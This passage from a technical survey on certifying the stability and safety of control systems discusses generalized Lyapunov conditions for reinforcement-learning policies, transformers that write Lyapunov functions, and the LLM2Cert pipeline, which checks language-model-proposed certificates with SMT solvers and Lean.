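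The estimated maximum also becomes more sensitive to errors in ξ as states are added. For a smooth peak, their theorem gives ξ = −2/n with n states, and a peak on the edge of the region changes this only slightly. With two states, the estimated maximum is one σ above μ. With 500 states it is 250σ above μ, and fitting ξ as −0.005 instead of −0.004 would lower that to 200σ. Resampling captures the random part of this error, but not the error from using a distribution that is exact only for infinitely large blocks.

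### Letting V rise for a few steps

Another way to make the problem easier is to keep the controller fixed. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to keep a long-run penalty low, can produce controllers, called policies, that do more than the jointly trained ones. For example, a policy can swing a hanging pendulum upright with a motor that supplies at most a fifth of the greatest torque gravity exerts.

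Training usually also produces a value function J, which estimates the total future cost from each state. It resembles the LQR's cost-to-go, except that a cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. If the current step costs c, the value at the next state is (J − c)/γ. With γ = 0.99, J = 100 and c = 0.5, the next value is about 100.5, so J rises. J falls only where c exceeds (1 − γ)J, and a good policy may spend long periods in states where c does not.

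Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, add a trained correction to J and relax the decrease condition. A generalized Lyapunov function has to satisfy

(1/M) Σ σᵢ(x) V(xᵢ) < V(x)

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states and the weights σᵢ are nonnegative and average at least 1. If V were at least V(x) at all M states, the left side would be at least V(x) too. So V must be lower at one or more of them. Starting again from that state gives a still lower value within another M steps, and the motion converges even though V may rise in between.

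Suppose a discrete-time system takes (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0.1x₁), and V is the squared distance from the target. From (0, 1) the state moves to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.2), so V goes from 1 to 4 to 0.04. V fails the ordinary condition because it rises on the first step. It satisfies the generalized condition with M = 2 and weights 0 and 2, because every two steps multiply V by 0.04.

In the same example, the motion starts on the edge of the disc where V is at most 1, leaves the disc, and comes back. The disc is part of the region of attraction, but the system no longer has to stay inside it, so we cannot use it to prove that the system avoids an obstacle just outside.

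The relaxed condition uses M steps of simulation to allow a simpler V, but it does not make more systems stable. In the example, the sum of V at the current state and V at the next is an ordinary Lyapunov function. Long and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the relaxed condition with xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, where the optimal discounted controller stabilizes the system whenever γ is above 1/3. An earlier method that adds a quadratic term to J proves this only for γ above 0.81, and using two steps lowers the limit to 0.62. The gap comes from how the earlier method builds V, since V = x² proves stability for every γ above 1/3, where the state shrinks at every step. Long and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they present the gap as a limitation of classical Lyapunov analysis.

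For trained policies, Long and colleagues looked 15 steps ahead for the pendulum and 20 for a cartpole that also has to swing its pole up. A second network chose the weights at each state. Excluding a small ball around the target, the condition held at all 10,000 random test states for the pendulum and all one million for the cartpole. They call the policies certified, but random tests don't prove that the condition holds at every state. The pendulum test gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about three states in 10,000 violate it.

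They obtained proofs only when they trained the controller together with V, using α,β-CROWN and fixed weights. Going from one step to three increased the certified area from 43 to 90 for a pendulum and from 21.8 to 23.9 for path tracking. For the six-state 2D quadrotor, the certified volume grew by 10 percent, equivalent to less than 2 percent in width along each dimension. Verification took longer because the verifier had to bound every intermediate state.

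### When the controller cannot change

Joint learning can repair a violation by changing the controller, but with a fixed policy, gradient descent can change only V. If the policy does not hold the system at the goal, no V will work. Tariq and colleagues saw this after using four reinforcement learning algorithms to train 48 policies that steer the orientation or position of a rigid body. Most policies do not give a zero command at the goal, so they subtracted that offset and then tested whether the linearized system was stable. Nine policies failed, including all six that two of the algorithms had produced for motion in three dimensions. Those six settled close to the goal, which may be good enough in practice, but the goal itself was unstable after the correction, so the method could give no region for them.

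A neural V was unnecessary for 31 of the other 39 policies, because squared distance and a quadratic function from the linearized system each covered the whole ball of states under study, as the network did. The network gave a larger region on the remaining eight.

Keeping certification separate from training is more useful when the hardware changes. Tariq and colleagues simulated actuators that were too strong, too weak or misaligned, and computed a new region for each case without retraining the policy. In the 55 cases they concentrated on, where quadratic functions fell well short, the network's region covered a median of 24 percentage points more of the starting states than either quadratic function's region. In 21 of the 32 cases with misaligned actuators, the old V no longer met the conditions throughout its old region, but every simulated motion from the ball still converged, so only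 the certificate had to be replaced.

Training each new V took 2.5 to 6.7 hours on two processor threads, while estimating the same function by simulating long motions took 18 to 48 minutes. The advantage of the network is that checking its conditions at a state takes only a single step, although most of these checks were not proofs.

A fixed policy is also harder to verify formally, because reinforcement learning, unlike CT-BaB, does not train networks to have tight bounds. Long and colleagues list verifying trained policies and learned weights as an open problem.

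### Training a transformer to write V

A short formula for V avoids some of these difficulties, though it is hard to find. People can read it, and algebra can sometimes prove the decrease condition right up to the target. For the tilted bowl and the linearized pendulum, V′ = −(x₁² + x₂²), which proves the condition without excluding a ball around the target.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, treated finding a Lyapunov function V as a translation problem. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to take a system's equations as input and output a formula for V. Training requires many systems with known Lyapunov functions, so the researchers generated these by choosing a random V first, then building a system that moves downhill on it and adding motion along the level sets, which leaves V unchanged.

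For V = x₁² + x₂², the downhill part could be (−x₁, −x₂). The direction (−x₂, x₁) runs along the level sets, and multiplying it by x₁ gives (−x₁x₂, x₁²). The sum is

x₁′ = −x₁ − x₁x₂
x₂′ = −x₂ + x₁²

The x₁²x₂ terms in V′ cancel, leaving −2(x₁² + x₂²). When V is more complicated, it is hard to infer from the simplified equations.

The best model found Lyapunov functions for 10.1 percent of random polynomial systems with two to five states, compared with 0.7 percent for a sum-of-squares solver and 0.3 percent for FOSSIL 2.0. A model trained on a broader mixture succeeded on 12.7 percent of non-polynomial systems with two or three states. These rates understate performance, because many of the random systems are probably unstable and have no Lyapunov function. The transformer also rediscovered a logarithmic Lyapunov function for the system that Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo had proved has no polynomial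 Lyapunov function.

The comparison with neural tools is uneven because Alfarano and colleagues wanted Lyapunov functions valid at every state, while those tools are designed for bounded regions. Alfarano and colleagues also take the system as given and do not design a controller.

### LLM2Cert

In Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, a general-purpose language model takes over the writing, and its mistakes go back to it as feedback. This is the counterexample loop again, with a language model in place of gradient descent:

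1. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes a formula for the certificate. If the system has a free input, it also proposes a controller.
2. A quick check at several thousand random states rejects bad candidates and returns the violations.
3. For most conditions, SMT solvers look for a counterexample, with a limit of 30 seconds each.
4. If they cannot settle a condition, or it does not suit them, the language model tries to prove it in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program whose small core checks every step of a mathematical proof.
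5. If a condition remains unproved, the model receives the details and proposes another candidate. It has up to five rounds and 40 minutes per system.

The language model's mistakes cannot produce a false certificate, because the solvers and Lean do the checking. The conditions are exact and have no excluded neighbourhood around the target.

One of the safety problems shows why Lean helps. The system has two states, its equations contain cos(x₁), and the states have no limits. The model proposed the barrier function B = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and a controller, which together have to keep the state inside the unit circle. That requires B to rise everywhere on the circle, where

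B′ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

dReal needs bounded variables, two other solvers do not support the cosine, and the fourth ran out of time. Yet the proof is short. On the circle, the first two terms add up to at least 1, the third is at least −0.7, and the last is never negative, so B′ is at least 0.3. The model's first two attempts in Lean failed on a missing name and incorrect syntax, and the third passed.

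Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 problems, of which it solved 81.

| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Stability | 21 of 26 |
| Region of attraction | 8 of 12 |
| Set that motions never leave | 7 of 13 |
| Safety | 45 of 54 |

Only the first two rows involve Lyapunov functions, and they account for 29 of the 81 solutions. Without Lean, the method solved 57 problems, and without the SMT solvers it solved 60. Lean mattered most for systems with sines, exponentials and similar functions. Even with 15 minutes per condition, the SMT solvers alone verified only 18 of the 40 certificates the full method had found for these systems, but all 41 for polynomial systems.

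Cao and colleagues found 29 entries in the literature with five or more states, but only seven remained after they removed repeats and systems whose extra states were decoupled or otherwise trivial. They therefore built 14 new systems with five to ten interacting states, and LLM2Cert solved eight of these. With only SMT solvers or only Lean, it solved one. The full LLM2Cert did better on problems from the literature, solving 66 of 80. The new systems may be harder, but the language model may also have seen published certificates for some of the old ones.

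FOSSIL 2.0 could accept 49 of the problems. It solved eight under its usual conditions, and five of the eight certificates passed the exact check. LLM2Cert solved 38 of the same 49. Alessandro Abate helped develop both tools, so inexperience with FOSSIL 2.0 is unlikely to explain the difference. Together, the other neural and algebraic tools that Cao and colleagues tried solved only two problems that LLM2Cert did not.

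Most of the 24 failures were timeouts, so a longer time limit or a stronger model would probably solve more cases. The full run took only two and a half hours.

LLM2Cert can propose a controller in all four tasks, but the benchmark problems often make this easy. The benchmark's pendulum has a second input that changes the angle directly, and its Lorenz system has one input for each state. In other problems, including a pendulum with a motor at the pivot, the controller is given. The language model also has instructions to prefer constant or linear controllers and to avoid large gains. The method does not try to enlarge the certified region. In a region-of-attraction task, this region only has to cover a given set of starting states, which for the Lorenz system is a ball of radius 0.3.
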